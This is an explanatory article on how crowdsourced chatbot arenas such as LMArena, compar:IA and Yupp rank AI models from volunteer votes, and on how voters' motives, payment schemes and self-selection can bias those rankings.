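# How the motives of volunteer evaluators distort crowdsourced chatbot rankings

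## How votes by volunteers become a chatbot ranking

A chatbot arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The operator pools the votes and publishes a ranking of the models. The largest of these sites opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. It ranks the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, observe that buyers use such rankings to choose models and that developers train models on similar human judgements. The votes come from volunteer evaluators, who choose to take part and are not hired for the work.

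AI models are usually tested with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena* that a model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, and that many of the things people want from a chatbot have no single correct answer. Arenas address these problems by having each visitor ask a fresh question and decide what counts as a good reply. The ranking therefore depends on who the visitors are and what they came to do.

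### One battle

In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt on any subject and the site shows two models' answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both models until a preference forms, but conversations in the early data averaged only 1.3 turns. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. A vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes.

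Voters get no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they doubted they could hold thousands of strangers to one standard, and LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* asks visitors only to pick the answer that "best fits your needs".

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing votes. LMArena's public ranking therefore excludes votes cast in "Side by Side" mode, where visitors choose the models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, since a chatbot may identify itself in its answer.

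The site also chooses which models face each other in each battle. In the 2024 design, it favoured pairs for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the results. The policy that Arena (2026) last updated in April requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least a fifth of them, which allows the remaining battles to include unreleased models that developers are testing privately. In a newer interface, visitors can ask a follow-up question after voting, and the site then draws a new pair of models and gives both the answer the visitor just voted for. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* identifies this as a main reason scores changed between the old interface and the new one.

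### From votes to rating points

Arena computes its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for working out the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. Each AI model gets a single number for its strength. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, and equal strengths give a probability of one half. The software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It includes all models in the same calculation, so the ratings of A and B can be compared through their results against C and D, even if A and B were never paired.

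The published figures use the scale of chess ratings, known as Elo. To get there, one multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, which is about 174, and adds an arbitrary constant. With R for the rating in points, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.562, or 64%, and a lead of 20 points gives 52.9%.

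In its first months, the site used the Elo procedure, which adjusts two ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it switched to a calculation that ignores the order of the votes, which made the ratings much steadier. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that a fixed version of a language model, unlike a chess player, does not improve with practice, so the order should make no difference. This argument holds only for models that stay fixed, and LMSYS, the academic group then in charge, conceded that developers can change a model they host without notice.

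University of Michigan researchers (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons, and warned that a new model might look stronger than it is. The ranking code described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* now reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. This addresses the imbalance, but the rating of a model with few votes is still uncertain.

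The rating formula has no place for ties, so they need their own rule. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. The record is less clear for "both are bad" votes. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Human level representation?* quoted early rating code that treated them as ties, whereas Stanford AIMS Lab coded them as losses in *Arena 140K*, its re-release of Arena votes for other researchers. Under the early rule, two excellent answers and two useless ones had the same effect on the ranking. Working from a public log of 1.8 million battles, Chen and colleagues put the share of "both are bad" votes at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

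Counting a tie as half a win also pulls ratings together. Suppose A wins 64% of the decisive votes against B, which would be worth 100 points, and 35% of their battles end without a winner. A's score is then 0.65 × 0.64 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 59.1%, and the gap shrinks to 64 points. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a tie means two models are equally good, which would justify the smaller gap. They used the ratings before each battle to predict its result in three sets of arena data, where 30 to 40% of battles were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by a relative 1 to 3%, even though the predicted results still included draws. A draw was 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two ratings made almost no difference. So a volunteer who asks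 easy questions and honestly reports ties pushes the ratings of strong and weak models closer together.

### Noise and bias

A published rating can differ from the quantity it is meant to measure because of noise and bias. Noise is random error that depends on which visitors happened to arrive and which pair of chatbots each of them saw. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Bias is error that consistently pushes the rating in one direction, and collecting more votes does not reduce it.

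Leaving ties aside, the 95% confidence interval around a nearly even result between two models extends about 0.98 / √n on either side, where n is the number of votes. A 20-point rating lead gives the stronger model an expected 52.9% of the votes, 2.9 percentage points above even. The margin of error falls below 2.9 points at about 1,160 votes. Because the observed share varies around 52.9%, there is still only about a 50% chance at that point that the interval will exclude 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,400 votes. If a third of battles end in a draw, collecting 1,160 decisive votes takes about 1,740 battles.

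The bias can be expressed in the same terms. For example, two models might be equally good, but some voters always choose the first, for whatever reason, while everyone else splits evenly.

| Gap in rating points | Leading model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes before a 95% interval excludes 50% | Share of one-sided voters who would create the gap between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 | 28% |
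| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 | 14% |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,160 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 | 1.4% |

Fewer than six such voters in a hundred are enough to add 20 points to a model's score. That is a lot at the top of the table. LMArena published its code with a sample ranking based on votes it had released in July 2025. The leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 26 points ahead of the runner-up, but the models in fourth to tenth place were within 18 points of one another. Twenty extra points would have lifted the tenth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to fourth.

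Arena now warns readers about noise by printing a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, showing the best and worst places compatible with the confidence intervals. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the July sample, OpenAI's o3 came fourth with 1,079 points and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Among the ten models in the sample, its spread runs from second place to ninth.

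Neither the interval nor the spread accounts for bias. If 6% of voters favour a model for its name, its length or its flattery, a million more votes will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Some biases can be estimated and subtracted, as Arena tries to do for length and formatting with a correction called style control. Others are deliberate, as when someone plants votes. Some biases don't change the ranking. A habit of clicking on the left-hand answer cancels out if each model appears on the left half the time. Votes cast entirely at random pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps but leaves the stronger model ahead. A bias changes the ranking only when voters favour or penalise something that one model does more than its neighbours.

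Chiang and colleagues made an early check of the voters against more careful judges. They gave Berkeley graduate students a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with a given student in 73 to 83% of cases, while two students agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the students preferred it 87 to 89% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

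This is reassuring about large differences, because the crowd and the students picked the same winner. The crowd gave it a smaller margin, much as random error would. But a sample of 160 is too small to provide evidence about small differences. Its margin of error at a near-even split is almost eight percentage points, and a bias of under three points would reorder the top ten.

### What the ranking estimates

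Whether a ranking is biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. Chiang and colleagues are exact about how pairs of models should count. They weight each battle based on how likely the site was to draw that pair, so that the result shows how the models would fare if all pairs met equally often. Their formula does not weight people or questions, so someone who votes 50 times counts 50 times, and a subject counts in proportion to its share of the traffic, which is larger for subjects that visitors enjoy asking about.

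The gap between two models' ratings estimates how often Arena's visitors, voting on answers to their own prompts, would favour one model over the other. That may be the right measure for a company whose customers resemble those visitors, but it differs from the preference of chatbot users in general and from what a hospital would want to know before letting a model summarise patient records. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They added that prompts from a chat website might not resemble professional use, and that they had studied helpfulness but not safety. At the time, 77% of conversations were in English.

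A chatbot's rating can also change because the voters change. In 2023 LMSYS noticed that the March version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. Users may have preferred the older model, but the two versions had been on the site at different times, and LMSYS listed a change in what visitors asked or how they voted among the possible causes. The original ratings weren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so LMSYS put the March version back online. After about 1,000 new votes it was still performing well, which is evidence that a change in the voters wasn't the whole explanation.

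### Who runs the arenas

Chatbot Arena came out of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, two other American universities and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The site gathered 4,700 valid votes in its first week, according to its launch post. By January 2024 it had around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and by the spring of 2025 it had more than 3 million.

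The project became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena in 2026. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* lists its founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive; Wei-Lin Chiang, the chief technology officer; and Ion Stoica, the chairman. All three co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the best-known evidence for the quality of the votes comes from people whose business now depends on those votes.

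Voting is free, and LMArena earns its income from other sources. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations, built on its users' feedback, to companies and AI developers, including the kind of laboratory whose models it ranks. By June 2026 its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The company claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to a Chinese report on the same deal, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Not all visitors vote, since the site also lets people just chat with a model.

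The French state runs its own arena for different purposes. A team in the Ministry of Culture built compar:IA to make the public more familiar with AI and to collect preference data (records of which answers people preferred) in languages that have little of it. Visitors chat with two unnamed models and state a preference, which they can explain using criteria such as relevance or usefulness. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates the energy the conversation used. The ministry anonymises the questions and votes and publishes them for anyone to train models on, and it has begun pilots in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark. On the home page, it urges visitors to help reach a vote target, which was 300,000 when the counter stood at 226,277.

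## Why people vote, and what points or pay change

Researchers know very little about why people vote in chatbot arenas. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) reported that no study had described the average user's incentives or behaviour. They suspected that some voters are apathetic and click more or less at random, but they could not estimate how many without such a study.

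LMArena doesn't pay its voters, but that rules out only one motive. It doesn't show that people vote thoughtfully or find voting worthwhile in itself, since an unpaid voter may just be bored and passing the time. LMArena nevertheless argues that because it pays nobody, the votes "come from intrinsic motivation". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this almost word for word as an established fact, and describes the votes as thoughtful judgements from a diverse community of experts.

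A motive for voting can affect the ranking if it changes who votes or how carefully they read, or if it makes them want a particular model to win.

### What an arena offers its visitors

Free use of chatbots is the obvious attraction, and Zhao and colleagues call it the main one, though they didn't measure it. The company's experience gives their guess some support. According to the notes to an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, published as *[State of Evals] LMArena's $100M Vision*, sign-in and saved chat histories brought consumers back. People who return to an old conversation are using the site as an ordinary chatbot. They probably have a real question and read the answers, which is good for the ranking, but voting is incidental to their visit because the answers appear whether or not they vote.

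Curiosity gives people a reason to vote, because the models' names appear only afterwards. Visitors who want to know which model wrote the better joke have to click one of the four buttons, and any of them reveals the names. LMArena tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote when they are unsure, but a curious visitor has a reason to vote anyway. The interview notes describe a related pleasure in testing unreleased models, which appear under secret codenames such as Google's "Nano Banana" and offer "the thrill of being first to vote". This is a chief executive's account of what customers enjoy, and nobody has measured how many votes that pleasure explains.

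Arena also appeals to the wish to help. LMArena has recruited visitors with the slogan "Prompt. Vote. Advance AI." and tells them in its voting guide that it shares some of their feedback with developers, who can then build better models "for people like you". A visitor who believes this has a selfish reason to vote honestly, because voting against their own preference would steer future models away from their taste. But this reason is weak because one vote among millions has almost no effect on any model.

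Finally, some visitors may want a certain company to win because they work there, like its products or have bet on the ranking. Unlike boredom or curiosity, this motive directly favours one model.

| Possible motive | What the site provides (observed) | Evidence that it produces votes |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of models | Leading chatbots at no charge, with saved chats | Inferred: saved chats bring people back, but chatting doesn't require a vote |
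| Curiosity | Names after the vote, early access to unreleased models | Inferred from the design and the chief executive's account |
| Play | A blind contest with an instant result | Inferred from other volunteer sites |
| Wish to help | A public ranking, feedback for developers | Inferred from other volunteer sites |
| Loyalty or profit | A chance to lift a favourite | Inferred for ordinary voters |

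The number of votes per person is another clue to why people vote. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a volunteer site where visitors compare AI-generated 3D objects. By the end of May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 each and a mean of 15.2. About 62% had voted ten times or fewer, and 3.7% had voted more than 50 times. Voting ten times or fewer looks more like curiosity or play than a lasting commitment to the project.

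These figures are too coarse to show whether a small group dominates the voting, though *3D Arena* takes them as a sign of broad engagement without dominant "super voters". The most active 3.7% of users are about 300 people. Their share of the votes could be anywhere from 12%, if each of them stopped at 51 votes, to 66%, if everyone else voted as little as the published figures allow. Under a formula like Arena's, which counts votes rather than people, the motives of these 300 could matter more than those of the other 7,800 users.

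### Five motives on LabintheWild

The best evidence about comparable volunteers comes from LabintheWild, a website where about 1,000 people a day take part in psychology and design experiments. They are unpaid and need no account. At the end, they get personal feedback, such as how their way of thinking compares with other people's.

Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017), in *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, first asked 178 of these volunteers why they had come. The five most common reasons were boredom, comparing themselves with others, fun, helping science and learning about themselves. The researchers then analysed data from 7,674 volunteers in three experiments, who rated each reason on a five-point scale before starting. One experiment asked people to rate the look of websites, another tested their thinking style, and the third tested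 their colour vision.

Most volunteers had several motives. Across the three experiments, fun and learning about oneself scored highest, averaging between 4.0 and 4.5. Helping science averaged 3.6 to 3.8, and boredom averaged 3.1 in each experiment. The ratings were only weakly correlated, so a volunteer's desire to help science was a poor guide to whether they were also bored.

Jun and colleagues use odds ratios to report how motives related to behaviour. An odds ratio of 1.2 for boredom means each extra point on the boredom scale multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.2, with the other motives held constant. The table lists the links they highlight in their discussion.

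| Motive | Experiment it favoured | Failing the attention check | Giving the same answer throughout | Dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | – | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Comparison | Website looks (1.09) | – | 1.14 | – |
| Fun | Colour vision (1.19) | – | 0.84 | – |
| Helping science | Website looks (1.13) | – | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Learning about oneself | Thinking style (1.64) | – | 0.76 | – |

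All three experiments were on the home page at the same time, and each drew a different mix of people. The strongest link was between wanting to learn about oneself and taking part in the experiment with the slogan "What is your thinking style?" The website experiment, which invited people to compare their preferences with those of others around the world, drew more people who wanted to compare themselves with others. Jun and colleagues suspect that the slogans caused these differences, although the tasks differed too.

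The attention check was a sentence in the consent form that asked people to click on its last word. Only 7.6% of the 1,999 people who received the check passed. The odds ratio for boredom was 1.44, but because nearly everyone failed, one extra point of boredom would lower an average pass rate only from 7.6% to about 5.4%. The check is also harsh, because many people who skip a consent form will still pay attention to the task.

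The researchers checked for lost attention again at the end, with four questions about how enjoyable the task had been. One question was reversed, so giving all four the same high or low rating was contradictory. About 10% of participants gave identical ratings anyway. This is a form of satisficing, or giving a merely good enough answer to save effort. Bored people and people who had come to compare themselves with others did it more often.

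About a fifth of the volunteers left before the end. Bored volunteers were slightly more likely to leave, and those who wanted to help science were less likely to. When Jun and colleagues controlled for age and gender, only wanting to help science still predicted who stayed. Younger volunteers tended to be more bored, so age may explain part of boredom's apparent effect.

Motives changed the results of the experiments only slightly. In the colour test, people who took part for comparison, fun or science were a little more accurate. Those who had given identical ratings at the end averaged 53.8 correct answers out of 84, compared with 56.0 for everyone else. In the website experiment, where people rated each site twice, those keen on comparison were a little less consistent. Motives had no effect on the thinking styles recorded in the third test.

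Jun and colleagues suggest that motives may matter less when a task is entirely subjective and each judgement stands alone. That may be true when arena voters choose between two poems, but many battles are more like the colour test. If a visitor asks about a tax rule and one model gets it wrong, an inattentive voter will miss the error.

Arena voters may also take less care than LabintheWild volunteers. A LabintheWild volunteer who answers carelessly gets a false report about their colour vision or thinking style, which spoils the reward, but an arena voter gets the correct names of the models however carelessly they vote. This is an inference from the two designs, since no study has put the same people through both.

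### How the wording of an appeal changes who comes

August, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) tested in *Framing Effect* whether slogans alone could change who took part. They prepared 18 slogans for three LabintheWild experiments and sorted them by the motive each appealed to, with fun and boredom as one category.

In a first test, 59 volunteers chose repeatedly between two slogans for the same experiment. When asked about their motives, they rated helping science highest, at an average of 4.22 out of 5. Yet they picked slogans about helping science least often, an average of 1.90 times out of a possible 5, compared with 3.19 for slogans about learning about oneself.

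People may exaggerate their nobler motives. Or they may want to help science but, since every experiment on the site does that, choose whichever sounds most interesting. Either way, a survey asking arena voters why they vote could be misleading about what brings them to a particular site or makes them click.

In the second test, which measured behaviour, the researchers showed volunteers links to two more experiments at the end of one, with randomly chosen slogans. Slogans on learning about oneself drew clicks from 10.4% of those who saw them, compared with 9.4% for fun, 8.6% for comparison and 7.5% for science. Individual slogans differed much more. For the same thinking-style experiment, "Support research on the way we think!" drew clicks from 2.9% and "Do you think like others?" from 11.5%.

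The slogans also changed who came. The most successful appeal, learning about oneself, drew the most bored volunteers. They rated their boredom at 3.57, compared with 3.14 for people who clicked on fun slogans and 3.09 for those who clicked on comparison slogans. Jun and colleagues estimate that an extra half point of boredom raises the odds of failing the attention check by about a fifth. August and colleagues found no difference in age or gender, so an operator who checked only those two would have missed the difference in boredom.

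Arena's slogan, "Prompt. Vote. Advance AI.", is closest to the science slogans, which drew the fewest clicks. The people who clicked on them gave the highest ratings to helping science, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Many of Arena's visitors may have come for a free chatbot and never noticed the slogan, so it is weak evidence that its voters are unusually public-spirited.

An appeal can also affect the work people do after they arrive. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment on Zooniverse, a platform where volunteers help scientists classify images. The researchers invited 3,300 registered volunteers to look at photographs of Kenyan rangeland and answer six questions about each, such as whether it showed trees or green grass. A random third got a plain invitation. Another third read an extra sentence saying their contributions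 would advance crowd science and machine learning. The rest read that their work would replace hired student assistants and save the researchers time. The project pages repeated each message.

Only 197 people took part. Those who received the plain invitation answered all the questions correctly for 35% of images, compared with 49% for those who had read about the scientific purpose and 45% for those who had read about saving labour. The improvement with the labour message could easily be chance. Volunteers with the plain invitation classified more than twice as many images as those with the labour message. After weighting output by accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found no significant difference between the groups.

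Lyons and Zhang couldn't tell whether the extra sentence made the same people work more carefully or attracted different people. Either would change the votes in an arena. More importantly here, quantity and quality moved in opposite directions. Arenas publicise how many votes they have collected. If arena voters behave like Zooniverse volunteers, a message that explains what the votes are for might produce fewer but better votes, and an operator that watched only the vote count would think the message had failed.

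Many citizen-science projects also reward volunteers with recognition. *Scientists@Home* describes reputation as an important motive in online communities and notes that projects often measure each volunteer's contribution and display it to others. These scores often reflect quality as well as quantity. Lyons and Zhang could judge the quality of volunteers' answers about photographs of grass by comparing them with their own answers and those of the herders who took the pictures. An arena would need to define a good vote before it could award points for quality.

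### Credits, scratch cards and cash at Yupp

Yupp, which launched in June 2025, tried to reward good votes with money. It worked much like other arenas, and users also gave reasons for their votes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at launch that users earned credits for this feedback, and earned more for better feedback. They could spend credits on using AI models or exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Yupp used the votes to rank models and sold anonymised feedback to AI companies.

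A prompt on Yupp cost 50 credits by default, according to Bankless' *yupp a refreshing take on train to earn*. After giving feedback, the user scratched off a digital card to reveal a reward. A reporter who tried the site for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* found that the cards usually paid up to 250 credits. At 1,000 credits to the dollar, a prompt cost five cents and a card usually paid up to 25 cents. Users could withdraw no more than $10 a day and $50 a month, and they needed a minimum balance, which Tom's Guide put at 5,000 credits and Bankless at 6,000. Yupp also gave bonuses for referrals and for keeping up a streak.

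This system rewarded users simply for voting. Even a user who only wanted a free chatbot had to keep giving feedback to earn the next prompt, so the system probably drew more votes from people with no interest in judging models.

Yupp also seemed to pay more for detailed feedback. The Tom's Guide reporter earned more after selecting more reasons for a choice, such as clarity, depth or factual accuracy, though the payouts were too random for the reporter to be certain. Ticking an extra box takes a second and doesn't require rereading the answers. Yupp couldn't directly see whether users really preferred the answers they chose, so any payment for "quality" had to depend on outward signs.

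The rewards also encouraged speed. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour. If every card had paid 250 credits and every prompt had cost 50, that would have taken 30 rounds, or one a minute, and smaller cards would have required a faster pace. Sign-up credits and bonuses may have supplied part of the sum. Still, the Berkeley students who rechecked Arena votes spent three to five minutes on each battle, and at that speed a user would have finished six to ten rounds in half an hour.

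Pay could even change what users ask. The reporter advised readers to try coding, image generation and logic puzzles because they tended to earn more. A user who took this advice would ask questions for the payout, and the ranking would reflect prompts that nobody otherwise needed answered.

According to Failory's *paid to use ai*, Yupp had 1.3 million users when it announced its closure on March 31, 2026. It had expected preference data to become extremely valuable as AI laboratories competed to improve their models. It needed that value to cover the cost of generating several answers to each prompt and paying users. Its closure doesn't show whether the votes were accurate, since a company can fail even with good data.

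### Whom cash, lotteries and charity gifts attract

Payment can also change a ranking by attracting different voters, even if each of them votes honestly. Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016) tested this in *You Get Who You Pay for* on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers first completed a paid survey about their values, and could then choose whether to do a second task, thinking of unusual uses for a common object.

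In the first experiment, some workers chose between a guaranteed 25 cents and a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $25. The two options have the same average value, and 36% took the lottery. Those who did were more inclined to take risks and cared more about independence and new experiences. Other workers chose between keeping 25 cents and giving it to charity, and 33% gave it away. Compared with those who kept the money, the givers cared more about other people's welfare, were older (42 on average, against 34) and were more often women (79% against 53%).

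Participants had to supply five ideas and could add up to five more. Those who chose the lottery supplied 6.5 on average, compared with 5.7 for those who chose the certain payment.

In real life, people rarely get to choose their reward, so the second experiment gave each of 817 workers a single offer to accept or decline. The offer was cash, a lottery ticket, a charity gift or no reward. Cash attracted the most people, followed by the lottery. The charity gift attracted fewer than offering no reward. The links between values and rewards held up. People who valued new experiences were more likely to accept the lottery, and people who valued others' welfare were more likely to work for charity.

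Once again, more participation didn't mean more effort. Workers who received 25 cents in cash offered 37% fewer extra ideas than unpaid workers, and those whose 25 cents went to charity offered 50% fewer. The lottery group offered about 20% more, but that difference could be due to chance. Rewards worth five cents had no detectable effect on participation or effort.

These sums are close to Yupp's, where a scratch card was worth between nothing and 25 cents. The random amount made the card somewhat like a lottery ticket. If Hsieh and Kocielnik's results carried over, Yupp would have attracted more people who enjoy risk and novelty than a site paying a fixed fee would. This would affect its ranking only if such people like different chatbot answers than other people do, which the experiments didn't examine. Also, Mechanical Turk workers expect pay, so they may react to a reward differently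 from people who visit a ranking site out of curiosity.

Projects that hire a panel, as HUMAINE does, can choose participants by age or background to offset this kind of self-selection, whereas an open arena accepts anyone the offer attracts.

### Why it is hard to pay for honesty

To avoid paying for careless clicks, a platform would have to identify honest, considered votes. For factual questions, it could mix in items with known answers and reward people who get them right. Preferences have no correct answer, so the usual alternative is to compare one person's vote with another's.

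The best-known example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2000s to label images. It paired strangers online and showed both the same picture. They couldn't communicate, and they scored points when they typed the same word, which then became a label for the picture. Von Ahn called such projects "games with a purpose", because people produced useful data while playing for fun. The scoring rule, known as output agreement, worked because the picture was almost the only thing the two players had in common. With thousands of possible words, the easiest way to match a stranger was to describe the picture.

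Arena voters choose from four buttons instead of thousands of words, and their votes are meant to show what people like. Suppose two strangers judge the same pair of answers, one long and one short, and each earns a point if their votes match. In half of such pairs, the long answer is clearly more useful and 90% of people prefer it. In the other half, people split evenly. Overall, 70% prefer the long answer. The voters know these proportions but can't tell which kind of pair they are judging.

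A voter's own reaction is a clue to what the other person will think. The chance that the other voter prefers the long answer is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.76 for a voter who prefers the long answer, and

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.57 for a voter who prefers the short one.

Someone who likes the short answer should therefore still expect the other person to choose the long one. If the other person votes honestly, an honest vote for the short answer earns 0.43 points on average and a false vote for the long answer earns 0.57, so output agreement rewards this voter for lying. If half the people who prefer short answers voted for the long one instead, its share of the vote would rise from 70% to 85%. Between two models that differed only in length, this would widen the gap from 147 rating points to 301.

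Peer prediction is an attempt to fix this. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005, and others have since developed many variants. It rewards people when their vote helps predict someone else's vote better than the overall averages would. In one simple variant, a voter who matches another voter earns one point divided by the chosen answer's overall share of the vote. A match on the long answer earns 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 points, and a match on the less popular short answer earns 1 / 0.3, or 3.33 points.

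| Voter really prefers | Votes for | Expected points, output agreement | Expected points, peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | Long (honest) | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| Long answer | Short | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Short answer | Short (honest) | 0.43 | 1.44 |
| Short answer | Long | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Under peer prediction, both kinds of voter expect to earn the most by voting honestly, provided that the other person is honest too. Someone who prefers the short answer still expects to be in the minority, but has reason to think that the minority for this pair is 43% instead of the usual 30%. That larger share, together with the higher payment for a rare match, makes it worth voting for the short answer.

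Using this in an arena would require a second voter for each battle. The operator could show the answers to another visitor, but that visitor didn't ask the question and may not know what the asker needed. For example, someone who asked for a two-line summary to read aloud at a meeting has a good reason to prefer the short answer, but a stranger might not guess it.

The bigger difficulty is that peer prediction depends on one person's preference being evidence about another's, which it may not be in matters of pure taste. Suppose that 70% of people like long answers, 30% like short ones, and everyone knows it. A voter then learns nothing new about the other person from their own preference. A vote for the long answer earns 0.7 × 1.43 = 1 point on average, and a vote for the short answer earns 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 point. Voters no longer earn more by lying, but they don't earn more by reading the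 answers either, and clicking at random takes less time.

The problem gets worse when voters know more than the operator. A voter who likes short answers might be able to tell from the question that 90% of people would want the long one this time. If the operator still uses the general figure of 70%, a vote for the long answer earns 0.9 × 1.43 = 1.29 points on average, and an honest vote earns 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33. Voters with unusual tastes who know what the majority wants would once again earn the most by voting with it.

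Voters can also earn points by following a shared rule without reading the answers. In the original example, if everybody always chose the short answer, every vote would match and earn 3.33 points, while honest voters average 1.19. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a defence in 2013. In a simple version of their method, a voter gains a point for matching another voter on the same pair and loses a point for matching another voter on an unrelated pair. If everyone always clicks the left-hand answer, they earn nothing, because they match just as often on unrelated pairs.

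But this doesn't stop people from using a rule that depends on the answers themselves. Suppose everyone clicks whichever answer has more headings and bullet points, and that answer is on the left half the time. Their votes always match on the same pair and match half the time on unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.5 points per vote. Honest readers who agree with each other 80% of the time, about as often as the Berkeley students did on one pair of models, earn 0.3. The scheme would therefore give people more points for glancing at the formatting than for reading the text.

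## Who votes, and whose taste the ranking records

Arena's ranking records only the tastes of people who choose to vote, so it is subject to self-selection. Some chatbot users visit the site, some visitors try a battle instead of just chatting, some of those people vote, and a few voters return dozens of times. At each step, the people who continue may like different answers from those who drop out.

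### From visitors to frequent voters

Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every 8.5 conversations. Some conversations, such as a chat with a single model, don't invite a vote, so this ratio doesn't show how often visitors pass up a chance to vote. Calculating the share of people who see a battle and leave without voting would require the number of battles, which these totals don't include.

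Vote totals are also hard to compare over time. In February 2026, Arena launched Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model best suited to it, and said that "5+ million real-world votes" powered it. A total of 82 million by June would mean about 77 million new votes in four months, so the two figures probably count different things.

People who see a battle and don't vote can still affect the result. Suppose visitors prefer model A in 500 battles and model B in another 500. If 30% of the people who prefer A vote and 25% of those who prefer B do, A gets 150 votes and B gets 125, which puts A ahead by 32 rating points. This could happen if A's answers made people curious about which model wrote them, while B's solved the problem and more people left without voting.

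Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers in the public log of 1.8 million battles up to August 2024, an average of 3.7 battles each. Among votes on frozen pairs, which are pairs of models whose versions never change, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%. These 4,000 to 5,000 identifiers averaged 55 to 70 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5. The 6% of identifiers that appeared over a period of at least a month cast 29% of them.

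LMSYS derived each voter's identifier from their network address, so someone who votes at home and on a phone may count as two people, while a whole office may count as one. Some of the busiest identifiers could be university campuses. Votes could therefore be more or less concentrated among people than among identifiers.

Arena's formula counts votes, so the busiest 1% of voters have 22 times as much influence as they would if each person counted equally. This affects the ranking only if their tastes differ from other voters'. If everyone else split evenly between two models, the busiest 1% would have to choose one of them 63% of the time to create a 20-point rating gap. That would be a large difference in taste, so smaller differences should change the order only where ratings are nearly equal.

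The busiest voters may be slightly harder to please. When Chen and colleagues excluded their votes, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17.1% to 16.7%, which implies that the busiest voters chose that option about 18.5% of the time. But these voters may have seen weaker models, or voted in later months when standards had risen. A "both are bad" vote doesn't favour either model, so the difference isn't evidence that frequent voters prefer different winners.

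### Why millions of votes don't cure self-selection

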